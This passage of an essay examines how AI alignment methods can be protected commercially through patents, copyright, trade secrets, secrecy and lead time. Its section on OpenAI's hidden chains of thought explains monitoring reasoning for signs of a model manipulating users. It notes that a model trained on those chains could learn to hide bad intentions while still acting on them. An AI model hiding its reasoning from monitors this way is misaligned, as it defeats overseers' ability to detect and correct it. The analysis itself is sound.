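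An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rejected the application as obvious. Baker Botts' *USPTO Appeals Review Panel Vacates PTAB Section 101 Rejection* recounts that the office's appeal board agreed and added its own ground for rejection, that the claims covered an abstract mathematical calculation. On 26 September 2025, a review panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, threw out the added ground. The USPTO's *Appeals Review Panel vacates PTAB new ground of rejection* lists the improvements the panel relied on: the model used less storage, the system was less complex, and the model could learn new tasks without losing what it had learned about earlier ones. The panel followed *Enfish*, a 2016 Federal Circuit decision that an improvement to how a computer works can be eligible for a patent even if it consists entirely of software.

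DeepMind still didn't get its patent because the panel left the obviousness rejection in place, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* points out. Squires and his colleagues thought this was the right way to limit patents. They wanted examiners to usually reject bad applications because the invention was old, obvious or badly described, without first declaring a whole field ineligible.

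The USPTO made the Appeals Review Panel decision binding on its appeal board on 4 November 2025 (*PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). In a later memo, it added the decision to its examiners' manual and told examiners to consider *Enfish* when they assess claims about machine learning. Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math* calls the result a material shift in favour of AI patents at the USPTO.

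Courts don't have to follow the patent office's view of eligibility, so a developer could be granted a patent and then lose it when it sued for infringement. The two decisions are compatible in principle, since Recentive hadn't improved a model and DeepMind said it had. But a drafter can't be sure how a judge will treat a method that falls between them. For example, a monitor that reads a model's features and blocks insecure code improves the system's output without changing the model.

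### Patenting a sparse autoencoder

An invention can be eligible for a patent and still not be worth patenting. Cohen and colleagues asked managers in the Carnegie Mellon survey why they had decided not to patent their most recent unpatented invention. Of these managers, 65.3% cited the ease of inventing around the patent, 54.8% the difficulty of showing that the invention was new, and 46.7% the amount of information they would have to disclose. Fewer cited the cost of applying (36.7%) or of defending the patent in court (25.3%). When asked for the most important reason, 24.3% chose disclosure, almost the same share as chose inventing around. Disclosure had seemed a much smaller problem in the Yale survey eleven years earlier, though one chemical company executive asked whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away".

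If Anthropic had tried to patent its 2023 method, the claim might have covered recording a layer's activity, training an autoencoder to reconstruct it with a penalty on the total strength of the features, and using the features to inspect the model. The first obstacle would have been novelty, because Cunningham and colleagues had published earlier. Neuroscientists had also used sparse coding since the 1990s to explain how the brain processes images, so an examiner would have had grounds to call a broad claim obvious.

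A narrower claim is easier to get but also easier to avoid, because a rival infringes only if it uses every element of the claim or a close equivalent. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders that keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero, so the training objective no longer needs the penalty λ‖f‖₁. Google DeepMind introduced two other designs the same year, and researchers also began to train transcoders, which predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activity. All of these researchers changed the architecture to get better features, not to avoid a patent, and they did so within about a year of the original papers. A lawyer could have written the claim to cover any way of making features sparse, but the older work would then have been an even bigger obstacle to getting the patent.

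Enforcement would be even harder. A sparse autoencoder reads a model's activity without changing the model, so an outsider can't tell from the model's answers, or even its published weights, whether the developer used one during training. American courts expect a patent owner to have some factual basis for suspecting infringement before they order a rival to open its records. That evidence would most likely come from research papers, safety reports and former employees. Developers that publish their safety work would therefore be the easiest to sue, which would give developers a reason to stop publishing.

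Patent infringement is easier to detect in formal verification. A manufacturer that shows regulators a proof about its insulin pump also reveals to a patent owner which method it used. Manufacturers could still avoid the patent by using other proof techniques, but the owner would at least know whom to investigate.

### What a patent adds to an innovation's value

*R&D and the Patent Premium* (Arora, Ceccagnoli and Cohen, 2003) uses the Carnegie Mellon data to estimate how much patenting changes the value of a new product. Suppose an innovation is worth v without a patent and xv with one, where x is the patent premium, and applying costs c. The firm should apply only if xv − c > v, or x > 1 + c/v. The paper estimates that v is about 2.9 times c, so a patent has to raise an innovation's value by about a third to be worth the cost.

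For the typical innovation, x was between 0.5 and 0.9, so patenting it would have reduced its value by 10% to 50%, even before the cost of applying, because rivals would have learned how it worked. But firms choose which innovations to patent, and for those they did patent, the expected gain was between 75% and 125%. Both concerns in the sparse autoencoder example were associated with low premiums. The premium was 60% lower for firms that had declined to patent something because of disclosure, and 34% lower for firms worried that rivals would invent around their patents.

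Patents still affected how much research firms did. In the model, a 10% rise in the patent premium increased a firm's research spending by about 6% on average, and by 4% to 5% in electronics and semiconductors, where firms relied more on other kinds of protection. Arora and colleagues could estimate the ratio of value to cost more reliably than the dollar amounts. They studied products, which patents protect better than processes. An interpretability method used inside the firm is a process, so its premium is probably lower than the average product's.

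Research cited in Recentive's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* found that investors value AI patents 9% more than other patents. That finding only compares patents with other patents, so it doesn't show that an AI developer would gain more from patenting a method than from keeping it secret.

### Why developers patent anyway

Many patents benefit their owners without stopping anyone from copying. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, managers gave their reasons for their most recent process patent application. Computer makers gave a distinctive pattern of reasons, though only 17 answered.

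| Reason for patenting a process | All industries | Computer makers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent copying | 77.6% | 70.6% |
| Block rivals' related patents | 63.6% | 58.8% |
| Prevent lawsuits | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| Use in negotiations | 37.0% | 70.6% |
| Enhance reputation | 34.0% | 23.5% |
| Earn licensing revenue | 23.3% | 35.3% |

Cohen and colleagues explained the difference by the number of patentable parts in a product. A new drug has few, so the patent owner can keep everyone else out. An electronic product may have hundreds, and no single firm owns the patents on them all. Firms therefore collect patents to trade rights with rivals or to retaliate if one sues. A semiconductor firm threatened with a suit would typically send back "a pound or two" of copies of its own patents and suggest that the other side was the real infringer.

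Large AI systems resemble electronic products, so one would expect developers to hold patents that they rarely enforce, and the public evidence fits this. Google holds patents on the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Its competitors use transformers openly, and Google isn't known to have sued any of them over this. In 2013 Google also promised not to assert certain listed patents against open-source software unless someone attacked Google first. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively, but the pledge doesn't protect anyone who brings or supports claims against the company, or who harms it or its users. "Harm" could cover a lot, so a competitor would be unwise to treat the pledge as a licence.

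Patents on alignment methods are hard to count because patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, and applicants may describe a model monitor as computer security. The DeepMind application is among the best documented examples of a large developer trying to patent a training method that could help with safety, but it is more about learning than alignment.

Developers can also protect themselves by publishing, because nobody else can get a valid patent on a method once it is in print. Some of the firms that Cohen and colleagues interviewed did this when they doubted they could get a patent themselves and feared a rival might. They published part of an invention and kept the rest secret. Papers on sparse autoencoders have the same effect, intended or not. They keep the basic method free for every developer to use, although anyone can still patent a new improvement to it.

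Newcomers benefit less from trading patent rights than firms with large collections do, because they have little to offer in exchange. Small firms in the survey were also more likely to cite the cost of defending a patent as a reason not to apply for one. An alignment start-up with one good patent would face both problems if it tried to enforce the patent against a company with thousands.

### Twenty years is short for basic theory

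Even if the law allowed patents on theorems, the 20-year term would suit agent foundations badly. A patent on logical induction filed in September 2016 would expire in September 2036. Half of that term has passed, and no developer is known to use the result in a product. If one started in 2034, the patent holder would have two years left to recover the whole investment. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1 million received in the eighteenth year would have been worth about $180,000 when the patent was filed.

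A later inventor who turned the theory into a training method could apply for a new patent, with a new 20-year term. The people who proved the theorem would get nothing from that patent unless they had also invented the method.

Interpretability methods change so quickly that a patent can last many years after it stops being useful, and the patent office may take much of the patent's term to grant it. DeepMind's researchers had published elastic weight consolidation by early 2017, and their patent application for it was still under rejection in late 2025.

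### Copyright and CompCert

Copyright costs almost nothing to obtain and lasts far longer than a patent, but it protects only the way an idea is expressed. The main international agreement on intellectual property excludes mathematical concepts from copyright protection. Anyone can therefore restate the theorems in the logical induction paper in their own words and build on them. Copyright becomes commercially useful when the theory leads to software that customers want to run.

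CompCert is a good example from formal verification. It is a compiler, a program that translates source code written in the C language into instructions for a processor. Ordinary compilers contain mistakes, which can put a bug into a program whose source code is correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French national research institute for computing, built CompCert together with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. Roughly, if the compiler turns a source program S into machine code C, and S has no undefined behaviour, then

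behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S)

so the machine code never does anything that the source code doesn't allow. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with huge numbers of random programs. The bugs they had found in the optimising stages of every other compiler were absent from CompCert. The few that they did find were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

Inria publishes the code and proof of the CompCert compiler, and anyone may use them for research or teaching. Commercial users must buy a licence from AbsInt, a German software company. MTU Friedrichshafen, an engine maker, has used CompCert for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power stations. A customer like this benefits from the proof being public, because its engineers and regulators can check it. The customer pays for the right to use the code and for support in getting the compiler through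 certification.

A competitor could study the proof and write its own verified compiler without infringing any copyright. But it would have to redo years of specialised work, which is a stronger barrier than any the law provides for the mathematics. That barrier would shrink if AI systems could do most of the work. Copyright might also cover less of the result, since American law requires a human author.

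The same arrangement could work for guaranteed safe AI in narrow fields. A firm could publish its proof about an insulin pump controller and charge manufacturers to use the controller, the world model and the specification. CompCert had an advantage because C already had a written standard that Leroy could turn into a specification. A firm that wanted to verify a general-purpose assistant would have to write the specification first. Interpretability research produces less that a firm could license. The code for a sparse autoencoder is easy to rewrite, and it isn't clear that copyright covers trained weights, because a computer produces them automatically. Logical induction has no practical code to license.

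### Selling an idea without giving it away

Someone who can't use a safety result might still sell it to a developer that can. But Arrow's disclosure problem makes the sale difficult, because buyers won't pay for an idea before they see it and don't need to pay afterwards. Patents are the standard solution. An inventor with a patent can explain the invention to a buyer, who still needs permission to use it.

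*Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms' Incentives for Technology Licensing* (Arora and Ceccagnoli, 2006) found that about 40% of firms with patents in the Carnegie Mellon data licensed technology to others, compared with 12% of firms without patents. Part of the gap may exist because firms that plan to license apply for patents first. The paper also found that more effective patents led to more licensing only among firms that lacked the specialised assets needed to bring an invention to market. Firms with those assets patented more but licensed less, since a stronger patent made it more profitable to keep the invention for their own products.

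By this logic, a large AI developer would keep a patented alignment method for its own models, and a small institute would license it out. But small institutes are also the most likely to work on theory that nobody can patent. An institute that does so has no patent to license, and it also lacks a model of its own in which to use the result.

The institute could try to prove that a method works without explaining the method. For example, a developer might plant several faults in a model and ask an interpretability team to find them. If the team succeeds, the developer knows the method is useful and can pay to learn it. The team can also sell the method together with its know-how, which the developer would struggle to copy from a description. A theorem is harder to sell in either way. The institute could use a zero-knowledge proof, a technique from cryptography, to convince a developer that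 a theorem has a proof without revealing the proof. But the developer would normally have to know what the theorem states and, once sure it was true, could often use it without seeing the proof.

Anton and Yao, economists whose model Arora and Ceccagnoli describe, showed how an inventor can sell an unpatented secret even after revealing it. Suppose a method is worth $10 million to a developer that uses it alone, but $4 million each to two developers that share it. The inventor explains the method to one developer and then asks for money. If that developer refuses, the inventor can sell the method to its rival. The first developer would then lose $6 million, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount to prevent the sale. Arora and Ceccagnoli considered the mechanism plausible but noted that nobody knew how often it works in practice.

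An alignment institute would find the threat awkward to use. The developer has no reason to pay for exclusivity if the institute intends to publish the method anyway, and if the institute promises not to publish, it earns its money by withholding a safety method from every other developer whose models could use it.

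## Secrecy

A developer that doesn't patent an alignment method can keep it secret. The managers in the Carnegie Mellon survey rated secrecy the most effective way to protect a process. Secrecy requires no application, has no expiry date and discloses nothing to rivals. But it stops working once somebody else learns the method, and a customer who wants evidence that a model is safe may not accept a method they can't examine.

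### What trade-secret law protects

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, including methods, designs and code. To qualify, the information must have actual or potential economic value because other people don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. Its owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, such as restricting access to files and having employees sign confidentiality agreements.

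The owner can sue anyone who gets, uses or reveals the secret by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. They don't include independent discovery or reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. A rival that learns a method in either way can use, sell or publish it, and publication ends the secret for everyone.

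Much of the know-how around sparse autoencoders would pass both tests. Knowing how to rescue features that never activate in a very large model could save a rival months of failed training runs. A record of what didn't work can be valuable for the same reason. An unpublished theorem like logical induction is a harder case. The statute accepts potential value, so a theorem could qualify before anyone has a use for it, but the owner would still have to explain how a competitor could make money from it.

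Courts also distinguish employees' knowledge from their skills. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for California and other western states, explains that a fact an employee memorised at work can be a trade secret, but the employee's personal skills are not. Interpreting a model's features well is largely a skill, so a developer's best interpretability researchers can take it to a competitor.

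### Staff who change employer

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 after losing several engineers to it. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes the allegations that one engineer, Xuechen Li, uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, copied code to his own device before joining OpenAI.

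Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reports that Lin dismissed this version in June and barred xAI from filing another. She considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work, and thought a ruling for xAI could expose employers to liability whenever they did. OpenAI denies acquiring xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

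An early court order that xAI won had also weakened its case. According to Beck Reed Riden, the order kept Li from working at OpenAI until he had deleted xAI's files, and OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Because Li never started work there, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used what he took.

In some American states, an employer can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job elsewhere. California, where many AI developers are based, rejects this argument because accepting it would turn an ordinary employment contract into an agreement not to compete, which the state opposes. There, the employer has to show that the rival actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret.

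Courts sometimes infer from circumstantial evidence that a trade secret was used. In 2019, the self-driving car company WeRide won a preliminary injunction against a competitor founded by its former chief executive. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have independently built the driving abilities that the competitor demonstrated ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide. The competitor had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. Language models provide fewer such clues, because every developer keeps releasing new capabilities. A stolen interpretability method would be even harder to detect, for the same reason that a patent on one is hard to enforce.

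Companies are filing more trade secret suits anyway. Schliep (2026), in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, reports that lawyers attribute the suits to fierce competition for engineers and to how little protection other intellectual property law gives AI. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, alleging that they had taken secrets to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware. OpenAI denied this and later filed its own claims. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple* reports that OpenAI accused a worker of taking confidential files back to Apple after six months at OpenAI, and that Apple said it had found no evidence of this. The case is pending, and neither it nor xAI's suit is about a safety method.

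Nobody seems to have published a good count of how often alignment researchers change employers. OpenAI claims that 400 people have left Apple to join it, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI Sues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft in California*, but OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit, and the figure mostly reflects the market for hardware engineers. A few careers are more informative. Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who worked with him at Anthropic, went on to lead a similar team at Google DeepMind. At least three developers have therefore employed people who learned interpretability research in the same small circle. A developer can pay its researchers enough to stay, but then the researchers capture part of the return that secrecy was supposed to protect.

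### Independent rediscovery

A secret can lose its value even if nobody leaks it, because others may discover it independently. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the same encryption method later known as RSA. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discovered the method independently in 1977 and started a company based on it. A company in GCHQ's position would have had no trade-secret claim against the researchers, because independent discovery is lawful.

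Rediscovery is most likely when many people work on the same problem with the same public tools. This was true of sparse autoencoders in 2023, when two groups published the method within weeks of each other.

Few people were working on logical uncertainty in 2016, so if logical induction had been kept secret, it might have taken rivals much longer to rediscover it. Secrets in alignment theory probably last longest in the areas rivals have the least reason to study, which are also the areas where a result earns the least.

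### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can learn a surprising amount about a model by using it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. For each prompt x, the teacher gives an answer y. Training then adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

−Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. If the student considers an answer only 1% likely, that answer adds about 4.6 to the total. At 50% it adds about 0.7. The student therefore learns to answer as the teacher would, without access to the teacher's weights, training data or code.

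Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of prompting its Claude models more than 16 million times through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October it was accusing seven. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the largest figures:

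| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July |

These are one company's accusations against its competitors. American agencies made similar accusations in September 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI overall has gained from distillation. China's government rejects the claims. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and considers the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

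Developers can make copying harder. Anthropic said early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The same article relays reports from anonymous sources that Moonshot and DeepSeek responded by turning to OpenAI's models. Rivals can also get around such safeguards by buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

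It is unclear whether distillation breaks trade-secret law. Distillation resembles reverse engineering, which is lawful, but a developer could argue that opening accounts under false names is misrepresentation, which is an improper means of acquiring a secret. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models, and accusations of distillation have so far been mainly about breaches of such terms. No court has ruled on these accusations.

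Distillation copies a model's behaviour but not the explanation for it, so it is a serious threat to the income from a safer model and a much smaller threat to the secrecy of the alignment method that made it safer. Suppose a developer uses a secret interpretability method to stop its coding model from writing insecure software. A student model trained on that model's code will probably pick up some of the safer practices, so the developer loses part of its advantage with customers. But the student's developer won't learn how to find the next fault, and it can't be sure that the good behaviour extends to situations missing from the copied answers.

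### OpenAI's hidden chains of thought

A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. It is useful to distillers because it shows the teacher model's method as well as its answer. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-generated summary instead of the raw chains. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the company considered user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's thinking when making this decision.

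Monitoring was one of OpenAI's reasons for hiding its models' chains of thought. OpenAI hoped to read the chains for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This works only if the model writes its thoughts down freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the chains to be polite or to follow its policies. A model trained that way could learn to keep bad intentions out of the text while still acting on them. But untrained chains may contain material that OpenAI doesn't want customers to see, and hiding the chains removes the pressure to train that material out.

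Unusually, secrecy helps this safety method work. However, the argument only supports hiding the chains of thought from ordinary users, because an independent researcher could read them without giving OpenAI any reason to train them differently. Competitive advantage is a reason for stricter secrecy, since anyone who sees the raw text could pass it to a rival. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave to each reason.

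Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers who build on o1 pay for reasoning text they never see. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, points out that at first they didn't even get the summary of that text.

OpenAI has since made summaries available to developers, but it still hides the raw chains of thought of its commercial models. Its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, are an exception, because anyone who runs them can read everything they write. OpenAI now also monitors chains of thought, as it envisaged in 2024. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training and behavioural testing. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract hidden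 reasoning from its models. It found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot, which has previously denied building its models through distillation.

OpenAI hides its models' raw chains of thought, which prevents rivals from training on them and lets the company monitor them without pressure to change them. Few other safety results will fit so well with keeping a commercial secret.

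### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published logical induction, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about AI misuse, in a field where researchers routinely post their papers online for free.

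In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, explained the policy with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster. MIRI would want to spread alignment theory as widely as possible if it turned out to be like this. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although it wasn't enough on its own to make a computer recognise a cat. If alignment theory was more like probability theory, publishing it might help other people build dangerous systems sooner. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight one had.

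Soares also had more ordinary reasons for the policy. Researchers had reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, because they didn't have to consider the dangers of an idea before having it. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted that outsiders got much from them. But he expected the policy to make recruiting harder for MIRI, reduce the feedback it got, and give donors less to judge it by. The longer MIRI held on to a result, the more likely someone else was to waste time duplicating the work.

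Two years later, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Its aim was to find new foundations for AI systems that would be easier to align than those trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used in today's models. He didn't know whether the cause of the failure was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

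Outsiders can't settle that question, because they haven't seen the work. Secrecy may have deprived MIRI of criticism that would have exposed a flaw early, but such an ambitious project could easily have failed in public too. The case is also weaker evidence about secret theorems than it seems, because Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, later described the 2017–2020 work as "engineering-heavy" in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. MIRI also kept publishing some agent foundations research during that period. In 2020 this included Cartesian frames, a new way to divide a situation into an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false.

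Some of the expected trouble with donors occurred. Secrecy didn't put off MIRI's largest funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, which still gave it $4.38 million in 2020. But in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader objected that withholding most of one's work is a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy wasn't why the institute published no complete list of its outputs and budgets. The employee also said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, even though it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

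MIRI withheld research because it feared what others might do with it, and it had no product that could make exclusive knowledge profitable. It planned to give away any results that proved harmless and useful, and was willing to share some of the rest with groups it trusted. A profit-seeking developer, by contrast, would rather keep a useful result from its rivals, including careful ones, and loses little by publishing a useless one. MIRI's policy therefore shows that an organisation can keep theory secret for years, and what drawbacks this may have, but not that secrecy can be profitable.

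### A proof that nobody can check

Secrecy has a disadvantage for safety research that it doesn't have for a product like a catalyst, which works equally well whether or not customers know what is in it. A safety proof is worth money partly because it changes what customers and regulators believe, and they have little reason to trust a proof they can't examine.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that a manufacturer's insulin pump controller is safe. The manufacturer announces that it has a proof of safety but won't show it. If the maker of an unsafe controller would be just as likely to announce this, the hospital should keep its estimate at 50%. In practice, a well-known company has a reputation to lose, so its announcement is some evidence of safety. The manufacturer can also promise to compensate injured patients, which is cheaper to promise if the controller is safe. But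 no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

A developer that stops its coding model from writing insecure code can keep the method secret, because customers can test the code. Secrecy is most harmful when the feared failure is rare or can't be observed until it is too late, because customers then have to rely on the developer's reasons for thinking the model is safe.

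Outsiders also find mistakes. When the University of Utah researchers tested the CompCert compiler, for example, they publicly showed the limits of its guarantee. A developer that keeps its proof and system secret has to find such gaps itself.

### Auditors and cryptographic proofs

The obvious reply is that a developer can show its evidence to a few people who promise to keep it secret. Suppose the hospital believes that an auditor would pass 95% of safe controllers and 10% of unsafe ones. If the controller passes, the chance that it is safe becomes

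(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 90%

and the hospital never needs to see the proof. But if the hospital suspects that the auditor would pass half of the unsafe controllers, the same result raises its estimate only to about 66%. The value of the audit depends on how strict outsiders think the auditor is, and a confidentiality agreement can make that hard to know. An auditor who can't publish its failures can't easily build a reputation for failing people.

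When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's raw chains of thought, which gave it evidence that the public didn't have. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said so in the report, which helps, but readers still can't know what a fully independent report would have contained.

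Financial auditors check confidential records against public accounting standards, and investors find their reports useful. There is no comparable standard for deciding whether an interpretability team has interpreted a model correctly, and two competent researchers can disagree about what the same feature represents. Confidential audits should therefore work better for a formal proof, where the auditor mainly has to judge whether the world model and specification are realistic.

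A developer could also use cryptography to avoid trusting an auditor with its secrets. The zero-knowledge proofs that might help an institute sell a theorem could help a manufacturer sell a controller:

1. The manufacturer publishes the specification, the world model and a commitment to its controller. The commitment is a short string that fixes which controller it means without revealing it.
2. It then proves in zero knowledge that it has a controller matching the commitment, and a valid proof that this controller meets the specification within the world model.
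3. The hospital checks the zero-knowledge proof and learns that the claim is true, but learns nothing else about the controller or the safety proof.

The hospital would still need to confirm that the pumps it buys run the same controller. More importantly, the specification and world model have to be public. If the manufacturer hid them, the hospital would know only that an unknown controller met an unknown standard. For guaranteed safe AI, the specification and world model are among the hardest parts to write, so cryptography would leave much of the investment unprotected.

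Computation time is a problem for large models. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues built a system that could prove, without revealing the weights, that a 13-billion-parameter language model had computed a particular output correctly. Each proof took up to 15 minutes, which might be acceptable for occasional tests but not for every answer a chatbot gives.

Cryptography helps interpretability even less. A developer could publish a testing program and prove cryptographically that running it on a secret model gave a certain result, but this wouldn't prove that the program detects what it is supposed to detect. Researchers would need to test that by trying the program on models whose faults they already know, and the results would be more convincing if more researchers could do so.

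### Where secrecy suits alignment theory

Interpretability is the best candidate for secrecy, as long as the developer uses it to improve its own models. Outsiders can't see the method in use or recover it by distillation, and its most valuable parts are hard to write down. The main risk is that the developer's researchers can legally take their skills to a rival. Secrecy becomes much less attractive if the developer wants to cite its interpretability work as evidence that a model is safe, because outsiders will discount the claim unless they can examine both the method and the model.

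A developer working on formal verification can more easily separate what it publishes from what it keeps secret. Finding a proof can take years, but a computer can check it without knowing how it was found. The developer can therefore publish the proof, specification and world model while keeping its proof-finding tools and working methods secret. Rivals could use and build on the specification for free, but they would have to produce proofs about their own systems. This protects some of the developer's investment without weakening the assurance it sells. AI systems that are good at mathematics could make proofs much easier to find, which would reduce this protection.

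Agent foundations gains almost nothing from commercial secrecy. A theorem is easy to define in a confidentiality agreement, so the law could in principle protect it better than it protects a researcher's skill. But there is no income to protect, and secrecy shuts out the few people able to find mistakes in the theorem or develop it further. If a result in this field became commercially valuable, it would probably be because it made AI systems more capable. A developer would then have a strong reason to keep it secret to stay ahead of competitors, and MIRI might also keep it secret to avoid speeding up AI development.

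## Lead time and the learning curve

A developer can earn back the cost of an alignment method by using it before its rivals for long enough, even if the method doesn't stay secret forever. Managers in the Yale survey rated lead time and the learning curve above every other way of protecting a process, including secrecy.

The same managers' answers suggest that a head start works best alongside secrecy. Levin and colleagues put 67 industries in a group where secrecy scored 4.6 for processes and lead time 5.4. In another group, of 38 industries, secrecy scored 2.8 and lead time 4.2. The grouping was loose, because ratings varied almost twice as much within groups as between them.

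### What a head start is worth

Suppose an interpretability method costs $20 million to develop and adds $40 million a year to a developer's profit until rivals have it too. The developer needs a lead of about six months to break even. With a lead of 3 months, it earns $10 million and loses half its investment. With a lead of 24 months, it earns $80 million, or about $73 million after discounting at 10% a year.

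A short lead is worth more if some of the gain outlasts it. Ignoring discounting, the method earns

V = GL + sGD

where G is the yearly gain, L is the lead in years, s is the share of the gain that remains after rivals catch up, and D is how many years that share lasts. If a quarter of the gain lasts for another two years, the developer earns an extra $20 million, and even the 3-month lead makes a profit. This may be why the Yale team found so little connection between how long copying took and how well lead time worked.

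For an AI developer, s depends mostly on whether customers stay. A customer who uses a model through a standard interface can often switch by changing a few lines of code, but a hospital that has spent a year testing its software with one model is much less likely to switch.

### How quickly others replicate interpretability methods

Of the three bodies of theory, only interpretability has enough dated replications to measure lead time. The table gives the time between each publication and the first comparable work from another group.

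| Step | Published | Next group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of superposition, then a sparse autoencoder to test it | September 2022 | December 2022 | 3 months |
| Sparse autoencoder on a small language model | October 2023 | By early December 2023 | 2 months at most |
| Sparse autoencoder on a commercial model | May 2024 | June 2024 | About 2 weeks |
| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | May 2025 | 2 months |
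| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | July 2026 | None |

Anthropic published the original work in every row. Even the early gaps were short. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that outsiders had independently investigated sparse autoencoders in response to the theory of superposition. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had reported the first results in December 2022, before Anthropic published any of its own. After Anthropic's paper, Neel Nanda replicated its main findings on another small model and released his code and two trained autoencoders. His *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a training run of about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

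Large models were a better test of whether Anthropic's experience gave it a lead. Anthropic (2024) estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team. The company took about seven and a half months to go from a small model to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. OpenAI published a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 about two weeks later, and Google DeepMind released a large set for its open Gemma 2 models that summer. OpenAI must have started work well before Anthropic published, so it was working in parallel rather than copying. Anthropic's public lead was only about two weeks, although by its own estimate it had about a third of the field's full-time positions.

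Attribution graphs trace how a model's features affect one another as it produces an answer. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, it activates features for Texas, which help to activate features for Austin. Researchers in Anthropic's own fellowship programme built the open-source version that appeared two months later, working with the non-profit behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. Anthropic therefore gave away whatever lead it had left, and the release isn't a clean case of outside replication.

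### The Jacobian lens

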